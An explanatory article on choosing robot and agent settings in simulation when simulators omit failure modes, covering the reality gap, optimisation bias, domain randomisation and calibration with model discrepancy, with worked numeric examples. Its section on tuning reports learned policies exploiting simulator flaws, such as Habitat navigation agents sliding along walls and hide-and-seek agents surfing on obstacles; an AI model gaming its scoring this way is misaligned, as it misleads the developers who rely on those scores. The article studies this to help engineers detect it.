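# Choosing AI system settings in simulation when the simulation omits important failure modes

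## How simulation is used to choose settings, and what it can leave out

Developers of robots, automated vehicles and software agents must choose many *settings*, which are values or rules fixed before the system is used. A delivery robot needs a speed limit, and a fault detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A walking robot needs a control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into movements. An agent built on a language model needs written instructions, for example on which refunds it may grant without asking a person.

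Developers often choose an AI system's settings by testing alternatives in a *simulator*, a computer model of the environment, equipment or people that the system will encounter. This method depends on the simulator including the system's *failure modes*, the distinct ways it can go wrong. A delivery robot, for example, might brake too late and hit an obstacle, or tip over on a kerb. If the simulator omits the cause of a failure mode, a setting can pass every simulated run and still fail in real use.

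### Why developers simulate first

The most obvious reason to choose settings in simulation is its low cost. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report, describes simulators as a quick and cheap way to explore design alternatives before running anything in the physical world. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

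For vehicles, the danger of road tests and the rarity of serious failures matter at least as much. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, that a road test exposes other road users to the very failures the testers are looking for. They add that showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change may require new evidence. A simulator can repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, ten thousand times without hurting anyone.

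A simulator also lets a developer test two settings on the same case, so that a difference in the result comes from the settings and not from conditions that only one robot met, such as wet leaves. But *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that small differences in arithmetic, event scheduling and timing can build up during a run until identical inputs give different outcomes.

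Faster simulations also tend to be less detailed. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a fast, simplified driving simulator with a slow, detailed one. The simplified simulator ran the most tests in every configuration and found the fewest failures. A method that combined simulators found, on average, 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed one alone. The study also used the detailed simulator to confirm failures, so these counts only cover failures in simulation. They still show that the number of runs is a poor measure of how thoroughly a system has been tested.

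Practitioners who use simulation daily are often content with it. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports what robot developers thought of computer-generated test scenarios. Half were marginally concerned about the difference between simulation and reality, and the other half were not concerned. Participants found that the simulated failures matched ones seen on real robots, though one would still retest on the real machine. That caution seems right, because a simulator can miss some real failures even when the failures it produces match real ones.

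### From simulator to release

Developers usually build a simulator, try settings in it, choose one, test that one physically, release the system, and compare its behaviour in use with the simulator's prediction.

Developers introduce omissions when they build the simulation. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) divides a simulated test into the subject (the system under test), its environment, its task, and an "oracle", the rule that decides whether the observed behaviour passes. Formally, the environment is everything in the universe except the subject. Nobody can simulate all of that, so developers choose a small part to include, often before anyone has seen the system fail.

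Some of what developers leave out of simulators is predictable. Aljalbout and colleagues report that few robot simulators model the battery, although a drop in its voltage reduces the force the motors can deliver. Simulators usually omit wear and heat too, and simulated sensors often have no latency, the delay between an event and the reading of it. Many real robots stop safely when too many radio messages are lost, but simulators almost never include this behaviour.

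Simulations for software agents have other gaps. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) says that its sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, differs from live service in load and data scale. The sandbox also cannot reproduce operator mistakes or policy changes at outside companies whose services the agent uses. These are one framework's stated limitations, and the list does not measure how often they cause failures.

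After building a simulator, engineers verify and calibrate it to improve it. *Verification* checks that the code correctly implements the simulator's model. *Calibration* adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output fits observed data. For instance, engineers might stop a real robot twenty times, then adjust the simulated braking force until the simulated stopping distances match the real ones. Neither process checks for anything missing from the model, so code without errors can still implement an incomplete model.

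The developer then tests each candidate setting in simulated situations, discards the settings that fail, and keeps the one that does best on the remaining goals, such as speed or cost.

Physical components are often tested before the whole system is tried in the real world. *Delta Debugging* describes three stages of testing. Model-in-the-loop tests use a mathematical model of the controller, software-in-the-loop tests run the real control software against a simulated setting, and hardware-in-the-loop tests connect physical components to the simulation. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) presents certification evidence as a similar series of stages that ends in real-world trials. Each step replaces a model with the real component, which has all its actual faults, including those that nobody thought to model.

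The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. A *paired test* reveals this gap by running the same case once in simulation and once in reality. Testers can use paired tests for *validation*, which means checking a simulator's predictions, for a stated use, against observations not used to calibrate it. *Physical AI* (2026), a book on robots and other embodied systems, says that engineers cannot use the same data both to fit a simulator and to show that the fit is accurate, or the same trials both to pick a control policy and to certify it.

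A simulation's *context of use* is the specific decision and operating conditions for which a developer offers it as evidence. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration, Pathmanathan (2024) tells manufacturers to begin with a question about the real world and gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. By the same logic, a developer who has validated a simulator only for choosing a robot's speed on dry pavement can't use it as evidence about snow.

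Real tests cost more than simulated ones and are harder to reproduce, so developers commonly use the two at different stages. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), on software testing in robotics, describes simulation during development and real-world testing for validation. Regulators are adopting a similar order. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, and for monitoring and reporting after release. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules also require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria.

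Whether an omission survives depends on how developers respond to the final comparison between simulated and real performance. In Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for moving a policy from simulation to reality, the last step is to adjust the simulator's parameters based on real performance and train again, which works when the parameters are at fault.

### Wrong values, omitted mechanisms and cases nobody ran

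Sometimes the simulator models the right cause with the wrong value, such as a friction coefficient that is too high. Measurement and calibration correct the error.

An *omitted mechanism* is a different kind of error. It is a cause of failure that the simulator cannot reproduce with any choice of inputs. *Physical AI* gives a twisting cable and a soft gripper pad as examples. If the model has no cable that can twist, changing its parameters will not add one. Someone has to discover the mechanism and add it to the model.

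Testing can also miss a dangerous situation that the simulator represents accurately. For example, the simulator may include hills and rain, but every test took place on a dry, level road. In this case, more simulated runs do help if they cover the missing conditions.

All three errors look alike from outside because the system passes in simulation and then fails in reality. *Physical AI* gives an illustrative case in which robots open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling, although the approach and grasp look correct in the logs. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot approaches in the same way but opens the drawer easily. This suggests that the drawer is the cause, and pulls with a force-sensing gripper then reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. More pulls on the old simulated drawer would not have revealed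 the damper, and the engineers can calibrate the two parts only after adding them to the model.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two errors that the reality gap can cause: *false confidence*, when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and a *false alarm*, when it fails in simulation but would not in reality. Omissions mostly produce false confidence, but they can also produce false alarms. Real robots often have protections, such as virtual walls, that their simulators lack, so a simulated robot may crash where the real one would have stopped.

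A false alarm wastes engineering time and may lead a developer to reject a good setting, while false confidence leaves a physical failure undetected. Engineers are also more likely to notice a false alarm, because they replay simulated failures to find the cause and may trace it to the simulator, but they have no such reason to examine a pass.

A stricter pass mark can reduce false confidence, but with more false alarms. It is an imprecise remedy for a mechanism the simulation omits, because the developer does not know how much margin that mechanism will use up.

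### An invented example: a robot that must stop within 3 metres

The robot, its camera and all the numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot must stop within 3 m of the point at which an obstacle comes into view. During its reaction time *t* the robot keeps rolling at speed *v* and covers *vt* metres. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate *a*, over a further *v*²/2*a* metres. The stopping distance is therefore

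*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

In the simulator, *t* is 0.2 s and *a* is 4 m/s². The developer tries speed limits in steps of 0.1 m/s to find the highest one that passes. At 4.1 m/s, the robot rolls 0.82 m and then brakes for 2.10 m, a total of 2.92 m. At 4.2 m/s, it needs 3.05 m and fails, so the developer chooses 4.1 m/s.

The real camera has a fault that the simulator omits. In 1 encounter in 1,000, it drops out just as the obstacle appears, which adds 0.5 s to the reaction time. The robot now rolls for 0.7 s and covers 2.87 m before the brakes engage. It needs 4.97 m in total to stop, but the obstacle is 3 m away, which leaves 13 cm for braking. Over that distance the robot slows only from 4.1 m/s to √(4.1² − 2 × 4 × 0.13) ≈ 3.97 m/s before it hits the obstacle. With 100 encounters a day, it would hit something about every ten days.

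| Speed limit | Stopping distance, camera working | Stopping distance, camera dropout | Speed at the obstacle after a dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 1.54 m | 2.94 m | stops in time |
| 2.9 m/s | 1.63 m | 3.08 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s | 2.23 m | 3.98 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 4.1 m/s | 2.92 m | 4.97 m | 4.0 m/s |

The fastest safe setting when the dropout occurs is about 2.8 m/s, almost a third slower than the developer's choice. A developer who didn't know about the dropout could have reached 2.8 m/s by adding a safety margin, but would have had to require the robot to stop within about 1.5 m in simulation, half the distance actually allowed. A developer who knew about the dropout would have better options. For example, 3.8 m/s would be safe if the robot started to brake no more than 0.1 s later than usual whenever images stopped arriving.

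The same example shows how the other errors differ. If the real brakes slow the robot at only 3 m/s², it needs 3.62 m to stop from 4.1 m/s. A few braking tests would reveal the wrong value and lower the limit to 3.6 m/s. If instead the simulator can model slopes but nobody ran one, a single simulated run on a 5% descent would have revealed the problem. Gravity reduces the braking there by about 0.5 m/s², so the robot needs 3.21 m to stop.

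No single value of *t* can reproduce the dropout. Setting *t* to 0.7 s would simulate a robot that reacts late at every encounter, whereas a robot with the dropout stops in 2.92 m on 999 occasions and needs 4.97 m on the next. Its average reaction time is 0.2005 s, which would not raise suspicion. A developer who knows about the dropout can use a pessimistic value of *t* to account for it, but cannot work out that value from the simulator alone.

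Suppose the developer simulates the 4.1 m/s setting a million times and the robot stops every time. A common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* after *n* independent runs without a failure, which here means fewer than 3 failures per million runs. This limit is correct for the simulated robot, but the real robot's failure rate is more than 300 times the limit.

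The million runs provide no evidence about how often the real camera drops out, because the simulator never includes a dropout. The developer would see the same million clean runs whether the real camera never dropped out, dropped out in 1 encounter in 1,000, or dropped out in every second encounter. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that repeating simulations can reduce sampling uncertainty, the error that comes from having too few runs, but does not remove systematic errors in the model.

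If the simulator had included the dropout at its real rate, a million runs would have produced about 1,000 collisions, and the chance of at least one collision in the first 5,000 runs would have been above 99%. Physical encounters do provide information about the real camera, but with a dropout in only 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a developer would need thousands of encounters to have a good chance of seeing even one dropout.

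## Why tuning in a simulator favours settings that exploit its gaps

The delivery robot's developer tried speed limits one at a time and kept the fastest that passed. Developers with more settings to choose usually use a search program, which may try thousands of combinations. This makes the simulator's omissions more dangerous, because a search for the highest score tends to find the settings that gain most from them.

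### Three ways to search for a setting

A *parameter sweep* tries every value on a list. The developer supplies the list, such as speed limits from 1 to 5 m/s in steps of 0.1, and a rule for scoring each simulated run. The program runs every value the same number of times, averages each value's scores, and returns the value with the highest average. Sweeps are easy to understand, but the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. Five settings with ten values each make 100,000 combinations.

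*Bayesian optimisation* usually needs far fewer runs. The developer supplies a scoring rule and a range for each setting. After trying a few settings, the program fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of every untried setting and how uncertain each prediction is. An "acquisition function" then picks the next setting to try, balancing high predicted scores against high uncertainty. Each result updates the model, and the program finally returns the setting with the best score. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, estimate that the model needs about 5 to 10 samples before its predictions are useful. They use the method to adjust a simulator based on runs of a real robot, but it can also choose a robot's settings using simulated runs.

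*Reinforcement learning* searches for a whole control policy. The developer supplies a simulator, a policy with many adjustable numbers (usually a neural network), and a reward for each moment of a run, such as points for moving forward and a penalty for falling. The program runs the policy in the simulator and adjusts its numbers to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It maximises the expected total reward over a run, usually giving later rewards less weight, and returns the trained policy. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on 4,096 simulated robots at once, using nearly a billion samples for each policy.

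### Why the winning score is too high

All three methods overestimate how good their chosen setting is, even if the simulator is perfect. Let *J*(*x*) be the true average score of setting *x* in the simulator, and let *Ĵ*(*x*) be the average that the developer measures over a limited number of runs. The measured score is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average, so E[*Ĵ*(*x*)] = *J*(*x*). Now let *b* be the setting with the highest true score. The highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of *b*:

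max *Ĵ*(*x*) ≥ *Ĵ*(*b*).

This is true every time the developer repeats the experiment, so it is also true on average:

E[max *Ĵ*(*x*)] ≥ E[*Ĵ*(*b*)] = *J*(*b*) = max *J*(*x*).

On average, the highest of several noisy performance estimates is at least as high as the highest of their expected values. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the difference the *simulation optimisation bias*.

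Suppose ten settings each succeed in 90% of simulated runs, and a developer tries each one 100 times. Each measured success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 0.90 + 1.54 × 0.03 ≈ 0.946. The exact figure is 0.943, because success counts are only roughly normal. A developer who relied on the best score would therefore expect about 94% success from a setting that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs.

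More runs reduce this error. With 10,000 runs per setting, the expected best score falls to about 0.905. It takes fewer runs to test the winner another 100 times and count only the new results, which have an expected success rate of 0.90.

### An error that more runs do not reduce

An omitted mechanism causes a different error. The score of setting *x* in the simulator is

*S*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) + *G*(*x*),

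where *R*(*x*) is its score in reality and *G*(*x*) is what it gains because the simulator lacks the mechanism. Given unlimited runs, a search finds the setting with the highest *S*, whether that score comes from *R* or from *G*. If every setting gained the same amount, the developer would overestimate performance but still choose the right setting. The choice goes wrong when some settings gain much more than others.

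A hypothetical search compares two control policies for a warehouse robot by their success rates in simulation. The first policy corners slowly and succeeds in 95% of simulated runs and 94% of real ones. The second corners so fast that the robot skids wherever the floor is dusty. It succeeds in 99% of simulated runs, because the simulator has no dust, but in only 60% of real ones. The search picks the second policy, and more simulated runs would only confirm the 99%.

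In their 2019 proof, Muratore and colleagues treat the real system as one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated ones, so the proof does not cover simulators that omit important failure modes. But they warn that a learning program will use flawed physics whenever doing so raises the simulated score, and that the resulting policy can damage the robot. In their 2020 paper, they add that the optimistic bias gets worse when the model omits physical phenomena.

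A search with more freedom has more ways to benefit from what the simulator omits. A sweep over speed limits can only choose a limit, whereas reinforcement learning chooses an action at every moment and can arrive at behaviour that no engineer would have listed as an option. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) cites two examples. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve walking instead became tall and fell over, and agents playing hide-and-seek used a quirk of the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles.

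### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues also measured how well Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, predicted a real robot's performance. Habitat was used for a 2019 competition in which software agents had to reach given coordinates in unfamiliar rooms. The researchers trained nine navigation models with reinforcement learning. The models differed in their sensors and in the simulator's settings during training.

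The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different layouts, scanned each layout in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every model then attempted the same five routes per layout, three times each in simulation and three times each on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. Of the 810 runs, the 405 on the robot took 40.5 hours.

With settings close to the competition's, the correlation between simulated and real success across the nine models was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Eight of the nine models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely.

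Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Models learned to take shortcuts by driving into walls and sliding around corners. These shortcuts also improved their efficiency scores, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even when the line went through a wall.

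The researchers changed Habitat's code to turn sliding off, then tested 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random movement error. The correlation between simulated and real results was highest with sliding off and no movement error, reaching 0.844 for success. For a score that also reflects path length, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality fell from nine to five.

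The 0.844 is probably optimistic, because it is the best of 22 results and the researchers selected and scored it on the same nine models. Learning to exploit sliding during training also cannot explain all of the original mismatch, since only three of the nine models had trained with sliding on. One model that trained without sliding still benefited when collisions carried no penalty. Its path score was 0.69 in the competition simulator, 0.42 with sliding off, and 0.44 on the real robot.

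A developer choosing by score in the competition simulator would also have picked the right model, but by a margin of only 0.01. The model with the best path score on the real robot, 0.74, came first in simulation with 0.81. Two models trained with sliding scored 0.80 in simulation but only 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot.

### Domain randomisation and its guarantee

*Domain randomisation* is a common way to stop a policy from depending on one version of the simulator. It varies the simulator's parameters at random during tuning, as follows:

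1. The developer builds a simulator and calibrates it as well as possible.
2. The developer chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each, such as floor friction between 0.6 and 1.4 times its usual value.
3. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a value for every parameter from its range.
4. The policy acts in that version of the simulator, and the program updates the policy based on the reward.
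5. After many runs, the developer uses the policy on the real system without further training.

The program searches for the policy *x* that maximises E[*J*(*x*, *m*)], where *m* is a randomly drawn version of the simulator and *J*(*x*, *m*) is the policy's expected score in that version. A policy that works at only one friction value scores badly on average, so training favours policies that work across the range.

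The result depends heavily on the ranges. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained policies for two simulated walking machines in one simulator and tested them in another. Adjusting the ranges using results from the second simulator gave performance that was on average 102% and 80% higher than with default ranges.

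Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that the method can work without any real-world data. They compare the total reward of the randomised policy in the real environment with that of the best possible policy there. If there are *M* versions of the simulator and each run has *H* steps, the difference is at most of the order of

*D* √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)),

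where *D* is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The difference grows more slowly than *H*, so the loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. Roughly, this is because a policy with a memory can use the early part of a run to work out which version it is in, and then act accordingly.

The guarantee has several assumptions:

- One of the simulator's versions matches the real environment.
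- Training finds the policy with the best average score.
- The policy can remember what has happened so far in the run.
- The system can always get from one state to another within a limited time. A robot that can fall downstairs and break does not meet this condition, and without it the loss can be of the same order as the worst possible.
- If the parameters vary continuously, versions close to the real one must give similar results, and the random draws must have some chance of landing close to it.

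The first assumption explains why domain randomisation can correct a wrong value but not, in general, an omission. Suppose the simulator's friction coefficient is 0.8, the real one is 0.5, and the developer tries values from 0.3 to 0.9. Some of the simulated runs will closely resemble reality. But if the real robot has a cable that twists and no version of the simulator includes a cable, no simulated run will match reality and the guarantee does not apply. The policy may still work if one of the varied parameters happens to have a similar effect, but the developer has no reason to count on that.

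Training on a wide range of parameter values can also be a poor substitute for measuring them, even when the simulator omits nothing. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used one simulated pendulum to stand in for reality and trained policies on another whose mass and length they could vary. Policies trained on wrong values scored −771 (closer to zero is better), and those trained on a wide range that included the true values scored −749, not significantly better. After only ten measuring runs on the "real" pendulum, policies trained on the estimated values scored −344. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy trained for the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they note that the widest ranges may also have needed longer training.

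Even a very accurate set of simulators may not be enough to keep a policy within safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which every simulator in the set is arbitrarily close to reality, but domain randomisation still produces a policy that breaks a safety limit in the real environment. The policy with the highest reward in training takes an action that slightly exceeds that limit in reality.

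### Can random variation cover what nobody modelled?

Defenders of domain randomisation reply that it works better in practice than this theory suggests. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) calls robustness to a wrongly specified model a key explanation for the method's success in robotics, though its own theory does not cover that case. The argument is that a policy has to leave some margin to cope with random pushes, delays and changes in friction, and that this margin may also absorb effects nobody modelled. A walking robot that has learned to recover from pushes might also recover when a loose tile moves under its foot.

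Cha and colleagues tested this idea on a 1.8-metre humanoid robot. They point out that varying a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding forces at the robot's joints, but only forces that the simulator's equations can produce. Their method instead adds forces from small neural networks with random weights, so the forces depend on what the robot is doing and change from run to run. These forces can resemble the effects of a mechanism missing from the simulator, even if no one knows what that mechanism is.

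The researchers then added springs to the simulated robot's joints, which had not been there during training, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation collapsed or stood still. Those trained with simpler random forces averaged 0.06 m/s, and those trained with the new method averaged 0.36 m/s. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, some trained with simpler forces got across, and all trained with the new method did. This is good evidence that adding noise in training can compensate for some unmodelled effects, although the researchers were testing their own method and used few training runs. Even the best policies lost more than half their speed when the springs were present.

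Ordinary randomisation also failed on a six-legged robot called Saturn Lite. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) first varied the inertia, viscous friction and control parameters of the robot's joints. They left out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move, as developers usually do. In a second simulator, the resulting policy performed best of the three they tried, but the real robot could only walk backwards and fell when it tried to walk forwards.

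The researchers measured about nine times as much static friction in the joint they tested as in the same joint on a common four-legged robot. The tested joint's waterproof seals probably caused much of the difference. When the researchers added static friction to the simulator and varied it over a wide range, the resulting policy walked steadily and climbed stairs on the real robot, but it jittered and jumped in the second simulator. A developer who had used the second simulator to choose between the two policies would have picked the one that fell. The paper does not report how many trials the researchers ran, but the difference in behaviour was large.

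Other researchers have tested the margin by leaving out a factor they know how to simulate. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a simulated robot had to grasp a screw while conditions varied. A policy trained with every type of variation succeeded in 77.5% of trials. A policy trained without control delays and movement errors did almost as well when they were present, at 72.5%, as did one trained without changes in the table's size and position and the robot's torso height, at 70.0% when these varied. A policy trained with only one background never succeeded when the background changed. The extra variation also lowered success under fixed conditions, where leaving out either the table and torso changes or the background changes raised it from 72.5% to 87.5%.

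*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports a similar test. Success fell below 70% when training no longer varied the properties of the soil or of the obstacles, and to about 80% when it no longer varied the camera. Varying the other factors did not fully make up for the missing variation.

Tests on real robots are mixed too. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height in simulation brought the largest gains in real-world success, and that varying all five chosen factors worked best. The simulator contained all of those factors, so the result supports domain randomisation as a way to cover known differences. For underwater robots, *FinsSim* (2026) reports that randomisation did not always help, and that its effect depended on the water model, the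 task and the random seed.

Random variation can therefore compensate for an omitted mechanism, but the developer cannot tell in advance whether it will. It seems to work best when the missing mechanism affects something that training already disturbs by a similar amount, such as the forces at a joint. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to be more useful when the simulator is missing a mechanism, but they did not test this.

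Leaving out one factor at a time gives a developer some idea of how much margin a policy has, but only for factors already in the simulator. Hu and colleagues could not have run this test for static friction before they knew it mattered, and they measured it only after the real robot had fallen.

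## How fitting a simulator to data can hide a missing mechanism

A simulator that lacks an important mechanism can still closely match measurements, because calibration may give its parameters false values that make up for the missing mechanism. Engineers often trust a calibrated simulator because of this match, but the match can fail under new conditions, including those in which the system will be used.

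### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan published an equation that separates a simulator's own errors from errors of measurement. In the form used by Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, it is

*z* = *f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*,

or, in words, observation = simulator output at the true parameters + model discrepancy + measurement error.

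- *z* is a measurement of the real system, such as a robot's stopping distance.
- *x* stands for the conditions that engineers control, such as the robot's speed when it starts to brake. A setting is part of *x*.
- *θ* stands for the simulator's parameters, such as the strength of the brakes, and *f*(*x*, *θ*) is the simulator's output when they have their true values.
- *δ*(*x*) is the *model discrepancy*, the difference that remains between simulator and reality even when the parameters have their true values. Omitted mechanisms and oversimplified equations both contribute to it.
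- *ε* is measurement error, which changes at random from one measurement to the next.

Averaging 100 measurements taken at the same speed makes the random error ten times smaller but leaves the discrepancy unchanged.

Ordinary calibration leaves out the discrepancy term *δ* and assumes that the simulator, with the right parameters, would reproduce the data apart from measurement error. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails, because engineers commonly prefer simple models to more accurate complex ones. Without *δ*, the discrepancy distorts the parameter estimates or looks like noise.

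### A machine with unmodelled friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. According to O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of lecture slides, an effort of *x* really produces

0.65*x* / (1 + *x*/20)

units of work. At very low effort the machine produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises. The simulator has no friction and predicts *θx*. The true value of *θ* is 0.65, the machine's efficiency before friction matters.

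An engineer who doesn't know about the friction measures the machine's output at efforts between 0 and 4, then chooses the *θ* that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(*z* − *θx*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

*θ̂* = Σ*xz* / Σ*x*².

Replacing *z* with 0.65*x* + *δ*(*x*) + *ε* shows where the estimate goes wrong:

*θ̂* = 0.65 + Σ*xδ*(*x*) / Σ*x*² + Σ*xε* / Σ*x*².

The last term comes from measurement error and shrinks towards zero as the engineer collects more data. The middle term comes from friction, and for measurements spread evenly from 0 to 4 it approaches −0.084 rather than zero, so *θ̂* approaches 0.566.

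| Effort | Real output | Fitted simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.40 | +13% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.66 | +31% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.32 | +74% |

At efforts between 0 and 4, the fitted simulator is off by at most 0.1 units. With the true *θ* of 0.65, it would be off by 0.43 units at an effort of 4. The incorrect fitted *θ* therefore matches the data better than the true one, and it hides more than three-quarters of the error at that point.

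Suppose a developer uses the fitted simulator to choose the lowest effort setting that produces 5 units of work. The simulator gives a setting of about 8.8, but the real machine produces only 4.0 units at that setting and needs 12.5 to produce 5. If the developer needed 13 units, the simulator would give a setting of 23, although the real machine cannot produce 13 units at any setting.

Collecting more data from the same range makes the engineer more confident in the wrong value. With 11 measurements between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan estimated *θ* as 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the true value was three standard deviations away. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value was almost seven standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures only the uncertainty about the best-fitting *θ*, which differs from the true value.

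Fitting the simulator separately to data from different ranges can reveal the problem. With unlimited measurements, the best-fitting *θ* is 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. A physical constant should not depend on where an engineer measures it. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) lists incompatible estimates and physically implausible ones as signs that a simulator is wrong. An engineer who pools all the data into one fit will miss the incompatibility. Seeing it also takes plenty of data. With 11 measurements in each range, O'Hagan's estimates were 0.549 and 0.533, too uncertain to tell apart.

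O'Hagan's second example concerns predicting a peak temperature, which matters for failures such as overheating. An object placed in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator uses the wrong cooling law. When fitted to 91 measurements from early in the warming, it predicted a peak of 19.4 degrees, while the true peak was 12.2. When fitted to measurements that extended past the peak, it predicted 11.9, but the improvement came from a worse estimate of the initial heating rate, which rose from 10.6 to 12.8 when the true value was 10.

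### Adding a statistical model of the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan address this by estimating the discrepancy *δ* and the parameters *θ* together. They model *δ* as an unknown function with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimisation uses to predict results at untried settings. The Gaussian process assumes that *δ* changes smoothly, so a shortfall at an effort of 3 is evidence of a similar shortfall at 3.1. The method then finds combinations of *θ* and *δ* that fit the data and gives a range of plausible values for each.

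For the simple machine, this works well within the range of the data. O'Hagan reports that the corrected prediction at an effort of 1.5 is accurate and improves with more measurements. The range of plausible values for *θ* becomes much wider, which better reflects the uncertainty, but it still excludes 0.65 and doesn't narrow with more data. Far outside the measured range, the data provide no information about *δ*, so the prediction returns to that of the calibrated simulator.

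The remedy has this limit because many combinations of *θ* and *δ* fit the data equally well, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*. At an effort of 2, the real machine produces 1.18 units of work. One explanation is that the efficiency is 0.65, which gives 1.30 units, and 0.12 is lost. Another is that the efficiency is 0.50, which gives 1.00, and an unexplained gain adds 0.18. For any *θ*, some function *δ* makes up the difference at every effort, so we could not tell which explanation is right even with unlimited measurements.

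The choice of explanation makes little difference to predictions within the measured range, because both explanations give the same total. At an effort of 10, where nobody has measured *δ*, the first simulator predicts 6.5 units and the second 5.0, while the real output is 4.33. Wilkinson and Lanyon's rule of thumb is that a discrepancy model can correct a simulator's predictions, but correcting estimates of the simulator's parameters is much harder.

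Knowledge from outside the data can help separate the parameter from the discrepancy, *δ*. In the simple machine, an engineer might know that friction is negligible at very low effort and wastes more work as effort rises. O'Hagan built this in by requiring *δ* and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that only realistic assumptions of this kind recovered the true parameter. Nuclear TALENT's course example *The ball-drop model* reaches the same conclusion for a falling ball. Modeling the discrepancy with a standard Gaussian process gives good predictions at times with data, but estimating gravity reliably requires a better-informed discrepancy model.

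*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) splits the total error into a part caused by the simulator's structure and a part caused by wrong parameter values. Separating the two requires outside knowledge, because an engineer must fix the average structural error over some range in advance. Li and Xiong suggest setting this average to zero when nothing better is known, or setting it to zero over a smaller range where the simulator is known to be more accurate.

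In the simple machine example, the estimate of *θ* depends heavily on the range of efforts over which the average structural error is assumed to be zero. With unlimited data, assuming this for efforts from 0 to 4 gives 0.575, hardly better than ordinary least squares. Assuming it only for efforts from 0 to 0.5, where there is almost no friction, gives 0.639. The second estimate is better because it uses the engineer's knowledge of where friction is small.

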